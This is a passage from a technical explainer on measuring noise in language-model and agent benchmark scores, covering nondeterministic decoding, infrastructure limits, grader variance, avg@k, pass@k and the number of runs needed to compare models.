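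Turning on such a mode doesn't guarantee identical outputs. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes that vLLM and SGLang now offer by comparing logits bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons in every category, including those that varied only the batch. A mismatch in the last bits usually doesn't change a token, but evaluators should test the mode with their own model before relying on it.

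An evaluator can get identical outputs at temperatures above 0 by fixing the seed, the starting number that determines all the later "random" draws. If the seed and the logits are the same, the sampled text is the same. SGLang accepts a seed with each request, so an evaluator can give each run its own seed. The runs then differ from one another, but anyone with the same setup can reproduce them.

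A reproducible score can still be a poor measure of a model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME every time it ran with greedy decoding in FP32. When Yuan and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 0.7, it averaged about 54% over 64 runs.

Most of these solutions are available only to evaluators who run the model themselves. Someone who calls a closed model through a vendor's endpoint can't choose the number format or control what else is in the batch.

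### From one token to a failed task

In an agentic benchmark, a flipped token can change what the agent does next. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and recorded the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold, the median first difference was at token 5 with a temperature of 1.0 and at token 56 with a temperature of 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 with the recommended temperature of 0.6 and at token 32 with a temperature of 0. Runs at temperature 0 diverged later, but still usually within the first 1% of the trajectory.

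One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, the Django class that splits long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature 0, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

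In the first attempt, the model then guessed which file contained the class and searched only that file. In the second, it searched the whole directory, which returned more of the surrounding code. It found the right file both times, but the first attempt failed because the model inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second attempt, it put the method in the right place and passed.

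This shows how a small difference can grow, but not that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. The two attempts could also have diverged at many later points, and an attempt that began with "Let me search" might also have succeeded. To find out, a researcher would have to restart the model many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

Repeating a run can change the results of many tasks. For each of two models, *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts at web development tasks, made under the same conditions at temperature 0. The result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for the other.

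The overall score moves much less than this, because some tasks change from fail to pass while others change from pass to fail. If each of the 113 changes were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the net difference would typically be about

√113 ≈ 11 tasks

or 1.1 percentage points. Tasks in the same project may succeed or fail together, which would make the real figure larger. Still, two runs can have nearly the same score and disagree on more than a tenth of the tasks.

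### Whether temperature 0 reduces the spread

Many evaluators choose temperature 0 because they expect steadier scores. Bjarnason and colleagues remark that in their experiment the spread never decreased at temperature 0 and sometimes increased. These are their standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
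| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The increases are less solid than they look, because even a standard deviation from ten runs is a rough estimate. For m runs with normally distributed scores, its relative error is approximately

1 / √(2(m − 1))

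which is 24% for ten runs. A measured value of 1.5 points could easily be 1.2 or 1.8 if someone repeated the whole experiment. The biggest relative increase in the table is Qwen3-32B's, from 0.7 to 1.2 with nano-agent. If the true spread were the same at both temperatures, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

Across the six pairs, the pooled standard deviation is about 1.2 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.5 at temperature 0. If temperature 0 has the same relative effect in every pair, the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from a spread about 7% smaller to one almost 60% larger. So the experiment doesn't establish that temperature 0 makes scores noisier, but it does rule out a large reduction in noise.

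This fits with how early the trajectories split. Once two attempts diverge, each later model call has a different context, and it matters little whether a random draw or a rounding error caused the split. Temperature 0 may still make results more consistent for agents that take only a few steps. In Mehta's test on HotpotQA, where the agents needed about five steps per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always repeated the same sequence of actions at temperature 0.

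### Memory limits, time limits and server traffic

Agents also run code, and the machine that runs it can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents do tasks by typing commands. Each attempt ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own memory limit. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems.

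The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but stopped any container that went over it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system let containers go over it briefly. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with six memory settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

| Allowance | Attempts that failed because of infrastructure | Change in score |
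|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount as a strict limit | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points compared with the strict limit |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount made containers crash less often but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the agent solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had prevented.

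One task, for example, involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of standard data science tools. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit can therefore change which model scores higher.

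The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. With five times the baseline memory, the score was 1.54 points higher across 227 problems with ten attempts each. The standard error of that difference could be as large as 1.5 points, so the difference is weak evidence on its own, although the score rose with each increase in memory.

A fixed memory limit shifts the expected score, as temperature can. If the limit or the available hardware changes without the evaluator noticing, scores from supposedly identical runs differ more. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed memory and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to absorb brief peaks but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition.

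Time limits can have a similar effect, because an agent using a slow endpoint may run out of time on a task it would otherwise have solved. Anthropic says that time limits matter in some setups and that its pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because traffic affects the endpoint's speed. It hasn't formally measured this time-of-day effect. Spreading the runs over several times and days would at least keep one slow period from affecting all of them.

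### Graders that change their verdicts

SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Many other evaluations use a language model as the grader, and that model has its own sampling settings.

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without specifying a temperature, so the endpoint used its default of 1.0. When Tamba repeated the grading 20 times, borderline items switched between pass and fail, with disagreement as high as about 50% on some.

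Setting the grader's temperature to 0 made its verdicts more consistent, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba also set top-k to 1 to force greedy decoding. Because the items were borderline, this doesn't show how often a grader would change its verdict on a typical item. Recent Claude models don't accept a temperature of 0, so this setting is no longer available when they are the graders.

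A model grading the same responses can give different results between runs even at temperature 0, and higher temperatures can increase the variation. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a model grade 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) had models choose the safer of two responses and found that some graders changed their choice between runs at temperature 0. The paper notes that these graders may have judged the two responses about equally safe.

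How much this matters depends on what the evaluator does with the verdicts. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the grader tosses a coin on 50 of them. The number of passes among those 50 then has a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5 items

or 0.7 percentage points of the total score. That is less than the run-to-run variation of most of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested. But if a single failed item can block a model's release, a coin toss on that item can decide the matter.

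An evaluator can measure the grader's share of the noise by saving the model's outputs and grading them several times. The outputs stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the grader. Regrading costs much less than running the agent again.

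## Averaging repeated runs with avg@k

An evaluator who can't stop scores from varying between runs can still average much of the variation away. If a model attempts every task k times, avg@k is the share of all attempts that succeed. With N tasks and c_i successes on task i,

avg@k = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / (N k)

Avg@k equals the mean score of k runs. On 500 tasks with five attempts each, 1,500 successes in 2,500 attempts give an avg@5 of 60%. The expected value of avg@k is the expected score S for any k, so avg@4 and avg@64 estimate the same quantity, but avg@64 is more precise.

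### How fast the noise shrinks

Suppose task i succeeds with probability q_i. One attempt scores 1 or 0, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is q_i(1 − q_i). This is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time, and zero for one that it always or never solves. Averaging k independent attempts divides the variance by k. The benchmark score is the sum over N tasks divided by N, which divides the variance by N², so

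Var(avg@k) = Σ_i q_i(1 − q_i) / (N² k)

The standard error of avg@k is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth.

If a model always solves 250 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, never solves 150, and solves the other 100 half the time, its expected score is (250 + 50) / 500, or 60%. Only those last 100 tasks add noise. Their variances sum to 100 × 0.25 = 25, so a single run has a standard deviation of 5 tasks, or 1.0 percentage point. Averaging five runs (k = 5) reduces it to 5/√5 ≈ 2.2 tasks, or 0.45 points.

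If the model instead had a 60% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, the expected score would be the same but the standard deviation of a run would be 2.2 points, so the score alone doesn't determine the noise.

Small benchmarks need more repeats. On a 30-question test where q_i(1 − q_i) averages 0.1, the standard error on those fixed questions is √(0.1 / 30k):

| Attempts per question (k) | Standard error, in points |
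|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.7 |

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, found much the same in practice. They tested four models, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on a set of science questions and two years of AIME problems, 30 per year. Averages over 32 attempts were generally within about a point of averages over 64.

An average q(1 − q) of 0.1 is realistic for agents too. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 396 tool-use tasks, with three attempts at each. On average, 49.2% of attempts succeeded, the model succeeded at least once on 65.6% of tasks, and it succeeded all three times on 32.9%. The chance of at least one success in three is 3q − 3q² + q³, so these figures give an average q² of 0.383. The average of q(1 − q) is then 0.492 − 0.383 ≈ 0.11.

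On about 100 tasks, that implies a standard deviation of 3.3 points per run and an average gap of 5.6 points between the best and worst of three runs. *MultiVerse* reports a gap of at least 5 points in 148 of its 240 combinations of model, scaffold and task type, which is roughly what chance alone would produce.

An evaluator doesn't know the true q_i, but can estimate each task's variance from its repeats:

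s_i² = k/(k − 1) × (c_i/k)(1 − c_i/k)

and the standard error of avg@k is then (1/N) √(Σ_i s_i² / k). The factor k/(k − 1) matters when k is small, since leaving it out at k = 2 would halve the estimated variance. *RecurSciBench* (2026) reports standard errors in this form. A single attempt says nothing about its own variance, so where a task has only one valid run, *RecurSciBench* uses the average variance of the same agent's tasks in that scientific field.

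Another way is to divide the standard deviation of the k run scores by √k, but Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this can be quite inaccurate. With five runs, the result is typically off by about 35%. In the 500-task example, the task-by-task estimate from the same five runs would be off by only about 2%.

The task-by-task estimate assumes that tasks in the same run vary independently. If the endpoint is slow throughout one run, many tasks may time out together, and only the spread of the run scores will reflect this shared variation. Calculating both is useful because a run-to-run spread far above the task-by-task estimate suggests that something affected whole runs.

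### The DeepSeek-R1 protocol

Reporting such averages for reasoning models goes back to DeepSeek. For the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it averaged 16 runs at a temperature of 0.7 on AIME and a Chinese mathematics olympiad, but still used greedy decoding on a larger set of mathematics problems. In *DeepSeek-R1*, averaging became the default, with each question sampled k times at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. DeepSeek used 64 samples per question for AIME and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), 16 for MATH and Codeforces, and 8 for LiveCodeBench.

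DeepSeek correctly labels the result pass@1, because avg@k estimates pass@1. But the same label in another table may refer to a single run, so "avg@64" is less ambiguous.

Even 64 samples per question leave some noise on a test as small as AIME. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. If q_i(1 − q_i) averages 0.1, the standard error of DeepSeek-R1's score is 0.7 points, which is larger than its 0.6-point lead.

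### Noise from the choice of tasks

All these standard errors describe how far the score might move if the same model attempted the same 500 tasks again. They don't include the variation in score from using a different 500 tasks, which matters because most readers want to know how well the model does on tasks of this kind.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population. The variance then has two parts. Write B for the variance of the success probabilities between tasks, and W for the average of q_i(1 − q_i) within tasks. The variance of avg@k is

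B/N + W/(N k)

Repeated runs shrink only the second term. In the 500-task example, W is 0.05. The average of q² is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55, so B is 0.55 − 0.6² = 0.19.

| k | Standard error on the fixed 500 tasks | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.95 |

Five runs cut the noise on the fixed tasks by more than half, but the standard error for the wider population falls only from 2.2 to 2.0 points. The difference is larger on the 30-question test. If the expected score there is 60%, 32 attempts per question reduce the standard error to 1.0 points on the fixed questions, but only from 8.9 to 6.9 points for the wider population.

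Repeated runs reduce variance more when more tasks are borderline. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so W is 1/6 and B is 1/12. Two attempts per question reduce the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In the 500-task example, the maximum reduction is 21%.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, describe the split with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

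ICC = B / (B + W)

The ICC is 1 when each task gives the same result every time, and 0 when every task is equally likely to succeed, so that all the variation comes from repeats. The 500-task example has an ICC of 0.79.

B + W always equals S(1 − S), so a published mean and run-to-run standard deviation are enough to estimate the ICC. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on R2E-Gym with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That gives a W of 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11 out of a total of 0.23, so the ICC is about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.74 for Devstral-2 on nano-agent. These estimates are rough because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

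Mustahsan and colleagues had GPT-5, with web search, answer the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, 64 times each. It averaged 44.2%, with an ICC of 0.629. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.8 points for those 26 questions. But their 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 60% because it also allows for the choice of questions, so another thousand attempts at the same ones would barely narrow it.

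They also advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too, which seems too strict. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts, GPT-5 scored 77% and GPT-4o 64%, both with web search, but GPT-5's ICC was lower (0.50 against 0.74). With 64 attempts per question, the standard error of the accuracy gap on those questions is under a point, so GPT-5 was more accurate on them despite being less consistent.

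#### More tasks or more repeats

For estimating performance on the wider population of tasks, new tasks are usually a better use of a fixed number of attempts than repeats. With N × k attempts in total, the W term stays the same however the evaluator divides them, but the B term shrinks as N grows. In the example, one attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while five attempts at each of 100 tasks give 4.5 points. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend adding repeats only after using every available task.

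Repeated runs are still the only way to find out how reliable the model is on a particular task. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), an agent ranked the same 19 formulations of an underwater adhesive five times, and its scores ranged from 0.238 to 0.975.

#### A common mistake with repeated attempts

The formula √(S(1 − S) / (N k)) gives the wrong standard error because it treats all N × k attempts as independent. In the 500-task example with k = 5, it gives 0.98 points, but the correct value is 0.45 for the fixed tasks or 2.0 for the wider population. Miller warns against treating attempts this way, because several attempts at one question are not independent draws from the population. Mustahsan and colleagues print the formula, but their interval for GPT-5 on GAIA matches the correct method, which averages the attempts at each question and then measures the spread between questions.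 The formula would have given an interval of about 42% to 47%.

Related tasks cause a similar problem. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the shared passages. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so a standard error calculated as if the tasks were unrelated may also be too small.

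#### Which standard error to use

The fixed-task standard error suits questions about the benchmark itself, such as whether a new temperature changed one model's score on SWE-bench Verified. A claim that a model is good at fixing software needs the wider standard error, which includes noise from the choice of tasks. Wang argues that evaluators should ignore that noise only when they care about those specific tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering tasks, reports both kinds of interval, and the one that includes the choice of tasks is wider.

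When two models attempt the same tasks, much of the noise from the choice of tasks cancels, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. Wang compared many pairs of models this way and found that the noise between repeated runs was typically larger than the remaining task noise. Averaging therefore helps more when comparing models than the table above suggests, though the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference between them.

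#### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise between repeated runs, even though this might take less compute than averaging them. To see why, suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, and at T = 1 its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Under ideal greedy decoding, it always gets the questions above 0.5 right and the rest wrong.

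Greedy decoding keeps the expected score at 50% and removes the noise from repeats, but it raises B from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run at T = 1 has the same total variance per question (1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4), so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce it. At T = 1, averaging repeated runs could remove the 1/6, but under greedy decoding it can't remove any of the variance. If the chances range from 1/3 to 1 instead, greedy decoding also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator is no longer measuring the same thing.

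For questions like these, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct token directly, which gives the same result as averaging unlimited attempts. This doesn't work for a model that reasons before answering or for an agent, since the probability of success then depends on everything the model might write along the way.

### Pass@k, pass^k and majority voting

Evaluators also use repeated attempts to calculate pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. For a task with success probability q, they are 1 − (1 − q)^k and q^k, respectively. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless every task is certain to succeed or fail, while the expected value of avg@k stays the same.

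The table compares the 500-task example with two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times on SWE-bench Verified.

| | 500-task example | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | Devstral-2, nano-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, estimated by avg@k | 60.0% | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Pass@5 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| Pass^5 | 50.6% | 15.5% | 49.1% |

With five attempts, DeepSWE-preview would solve more than half of the tasks at least once (pass@5), but only 15.5% of them every time (pass^5). Pass@5 is informative when failed attempts matter little and success is easy to recognize, as for a hacker who can keep trying until an exploit works. It overstates what a user gets from an agent whose work nobody can check automatically. Pass^5 is more relevant to a company whose agent must handle the same request correctly every time.

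Pass@k can also make models look more alike than they are. In *CausalDS* (2026), three models attempted 45 data-analysis tasks ten times each. On the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k stayed close together as k grew. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, pass@5 approached Astra's, but pass^5 fell far below pass@5.

#### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator with n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, can estimate both for any k up to n:

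pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula is 1 minus the share of k-attempt groups that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks. With k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, and the average over tasks is avg@n.

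Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced this pass@k estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where they tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, with 200 samples per problem. They warn against substituting c/n for q in 1 − (1 − q)^k, because the result is biased. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeed. The estimator gives a pass@5 of 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78, while the substitution gives 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67. The substitution is equivalent to drawing five attempts with replacement, so it can count the same failure more than once. For pass^k, the same substitution gives a result that is too high on average.

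Applying the shortcut to the score of the whole benchmark is a worse mistake. In the 500-task example, 1 − 0.4^5 gives 99%, but the true pass@5 is 69.4%, because the model fails the 150 impossible tasks however often it tries. The value of n must also be the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that instead uses the number of unit tests in one attempt, which makes the result meaningless.

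#### Majority voting

In majority voting, the model answers each question k times, and the score is the share of questions on which its most common answer is correct. DeepSeek calls this cons@k, short for consensus. DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on AIME 2024, and voting raised its score to 86.7%.

Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one and hurts when it isn't. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on each of two questions, so its expected avg@65 is 40% on both. On the first question, it gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, and a vote among 65 answers is right about 95% of the time. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer in the other 60% of attempts, and the vote is right only about 5% of the time.

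A voting score measures a system that uses k times as much computation per answer as a single run. Comparing one model's cons@64 with another's avg@64 favors the first model if its most common answer is usually correct. Plain voting is also of little use on SWE-bench Verified, because two correct fixes rarely have identical code.

### Why pass@k can favor a higher temperature

The best temperature may be higher for pass@k than for avg@k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute this to the more varied attempts that higher temperatures produce, since a task counts as solved under pass@k if any attempt works.

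For example, suppose that at a low temperature a model almost always uses its most likely approach, which works on 40% of the tasks. Its success probability is 0.95 on those tasks and 0.01 on the rest. At a high temperature it makes more mistakes but also tries other approaches, so its success probability becomes 0.7 on the first group and 0.1 on the rest.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
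|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 38.6% | 34.0% |
| Pass@10 | 45.7% | 79.1% |
| Pass^10 | 23.9% | 1.1% |

The high temperature scores 4.6 points lower on pass@1 but 33 points higher on pass@10. Raising a problem's success rate per attempt from 0.01 to 0.1 adds little to the average of single attempts, but it raises the chance of at least one success in ten from 10% to 65%. The low temperature scores much higher on pass^10, because even a moderate failure rate makes ten successes in a row unlikely.

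But the best temperature doesn't keep rising. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a 2.7-billion-parameter model, probably because its outputs became too varied to be correct. Some researchers therefore choose a separate temperature for each k. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) tests five temperatures from 0.5 to 0.9 and reports the highest pass@k. Picking the highest score on the test itself biases the result upward, but 1,000 samples per problem at each temperature should keep the bias small.

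These are old models, and the exact temperatures don't carry over to current ones. But even with current models, a temperature tuned for pass@100 may be a poor choice for avg@k, and vice versa.

### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging removes only the variation between attempts. It can't correct for a badly chosen temperature, as DeepSWE-preview's runs at temperature 0 showed.

Faulty tasks are harder to notice because they can make scores look steadier. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, its success probability is zero and it adds no noise to the score. Twenty such tasks among 500 would cap every run at 96%, and averaging a thousand runs would not remove that cap.

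The same goes for mistakes in how the evaluator presents the questions. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the AIME problems that handle the figures differently, and scores changed by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, some evaluation programs always list the correct answer first. Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Each score was an average over 64 attempts, so chance explains little of these differences.

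Time limits can also affect every repeat. Mustahsan and colleagues marked answers wrong if they took longer than 120 seconds. A model that takes three minutes to answer a question would fail it 64 times out of 64, and its results would look perfectly consistent.

Repeats also have to be independent. When Zhu and colleagues gave every repeat the same fixed seed, the attempts were often nearly identical. For the smallest model, the average didn't change after the first attempt in 37 of 48 cases. Different seeds gave clearly different scores, so an "avg@16" from one seed can be almost as noisy as a single run.

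Zhu and colleagues' main experiment may have had a milder form of this problem. They repeated their 64-attempt averages for four models on two years of AIME, and in four of the eight cases the two scores matched to the first decimal place. Independent averages on 30 questions would typically differ by about a point and rarely match so closely. They say every response had a new random seed, but the matches suggest some of the random draws may have been the same.

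An error that all k runs share sets a floor under the noise. Suppose an evaluator starts all the runs on the same afternoon, and the endpoint's speed that day shifts the whole set of scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a single run also has 1 point of independent noise, the standard error of the average is

√(1 + 1/k)

or 1.10 points for five runs and 1.005 for a hundred. Calculating the error from the spread between those runs would give 0.45 and 0.1 points, because a shift common to all of them doesn't show up in their spread. This is another reason to spread the runs over several days.

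## Deciding how many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two models once each on the same benchmark, and one scores two points higher. A gap of that size is common even between equally good models. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two independent runs has a standard deviation of

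√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

If scores are normally distributed, the two runs will then differ by at least two points about 35% of the time and by at least three points about 16%. The table also covers the smallest and largest standard deviations in that experiment.

| Run-to-run standard deviation | Gap of 1 point or more | 2 or more | 3 or more | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 31% | 4% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
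| 1.5 points | 64% | 35% | 16% | 2% |
| 1.8 points | 69% | 43% | 24% | 5% |

Single runs can also hide a real difference. If one model is truly two points better and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the worse model still scores higher in about 17% of single-run comparisons.

### From a difference to a number of runs

To plan a comparison, an evaluator first chooses d, the smallest true difference worth detecting. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when the models are equally good. Power, usually set at 80%, is the chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

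If each model runs n times and s is the run-to-run standard deviation, each average has a variance of s²/n. The difference between the two averages therefore has a standard error of s√(2/n). At the 5% level, the evaluator declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around d, and it lands above a point 0.84 standard errors below d 80% of the time. So d must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

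d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With s = 1.5 and d = 2, n is 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs per model. With d = 1 it is 35.3, or 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same figures in their table of run counts:

| True difference | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
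| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter standards require more runs. For a two-point difference with s = 1.5, lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% raises the number of runs per model from 9 to 14. Keeping the 5% level but raising the power to 95% takes 15. The 1% level is sensible when making five comparisons at once, since five tests at 5% have up to a 25% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

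An evaluator with a fixed number of runs can instead solve the formula for the smallest difference they can reliably detect. With s = 1.5, that difference is 3.4 points with three runs per model, 2.7 points with five and 1.9 points with ten.

Even ten runs at each temperature can be too few to settle a comparison. With R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B scored 1.6 points lower at temperature 0 than at 0.6, a borderline result. If the true drop is 1.6 points, ten runs at each temperature would detect it only about 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 16 runs at each.

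Using too few runs also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With one run per model and s = 1.5, a gap must be at least 4.2 points to be significant. If the true difference is one point, every significant result is therefore at least four times too large or in the wrong direction.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that run scores are roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for an average over hundreds of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this in each of their 12 groups of ten runs, and 11 groups passed. The one failure is unremarkable, because 12 tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one failure even if every group is normal. However, ten runs are too few to reveal a modest departure from normality.

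It also assumes that s is known. The number of runs depends on s², so an error in s has a large effect. If ten pilot runs give s = 1.5, the true value could be 1.2 or 1.8, and a two-point difference would require 6 runs per model at 1.2 but 13 at 1.8. An evaluator who estimates s from the same runs as the difference should add about one run per model to the figures in the table. With only two runs per model, the cut-off for significance rises from 1.96 standard errors to 4.30.

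Finally, the formula holds the tasks fixed. Thirty-six runs per model could establish that one model scores a point higher on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but not whether it would also score higher on 500 other software issues.

### Comparing models task by task

Two overall scores don't show whether the models solved the same tasks. In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task and then averages the differences. If D_i is the difference on task i, the standard error of the average over N tasks is

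√(Var(D_i) / N)

When each model makes one attempt per task, tasks that both solve or both fail contribute a difference of zero. Suppose model A solves 310 of 500 tasks and model B solves 290, a gap of four points. The strength of the evidence depends on how far their successes overlap:

| | Little overlap | More overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 240 tasks | 280 tasks |
| Only A solves | 70 | 30 |
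| Only B solves | 50 | 10 |
| Neither solves | 140 | 180 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The gap is significant only in the second case. An unpaired analysis treats the two models as if they had attempted different tasks, so it gives a standard error of 3.1 points in both cases and does not show the difference between them.

Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance whenever the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. If repeats add no noise and the two models' scores vary equally across tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance in half. Pairing requires no extra runs if the evaluator has kept the result for each task.

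Pairing and averaging work best together. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing removes noise from the choice of tasks, so it reduces the number of attempts needed to support a claim about tasks of this kind in general. It doesn't reduce the run counts in the earlier table, because those counts are for comparing models on the same fixed tasks. The noise that remains there comes from separate attempts, and pairing can't cancel it.

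For such a claim, Miller gives a formula that includes both tasks and repeats. Write ω² for the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the models' success probabilities. W_A and W_B are each model's average of q(1 − q), the variance of a single attempt. With k attempts per task, the number of tasks needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + (W_A + W_B)/k) / d²

If repeats add no noise and ω² is 1/9, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 tasks. Many agentic benchmarks are much smaller.

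As an illustration for a 500-task benchmark, suppose W is 0.1 for both models and ω² is 0.04. These are the smallest differences that the evaluator would detect 80% of the time:

| Runs per model | On these 500 tasks | On tasks of this kind in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 |

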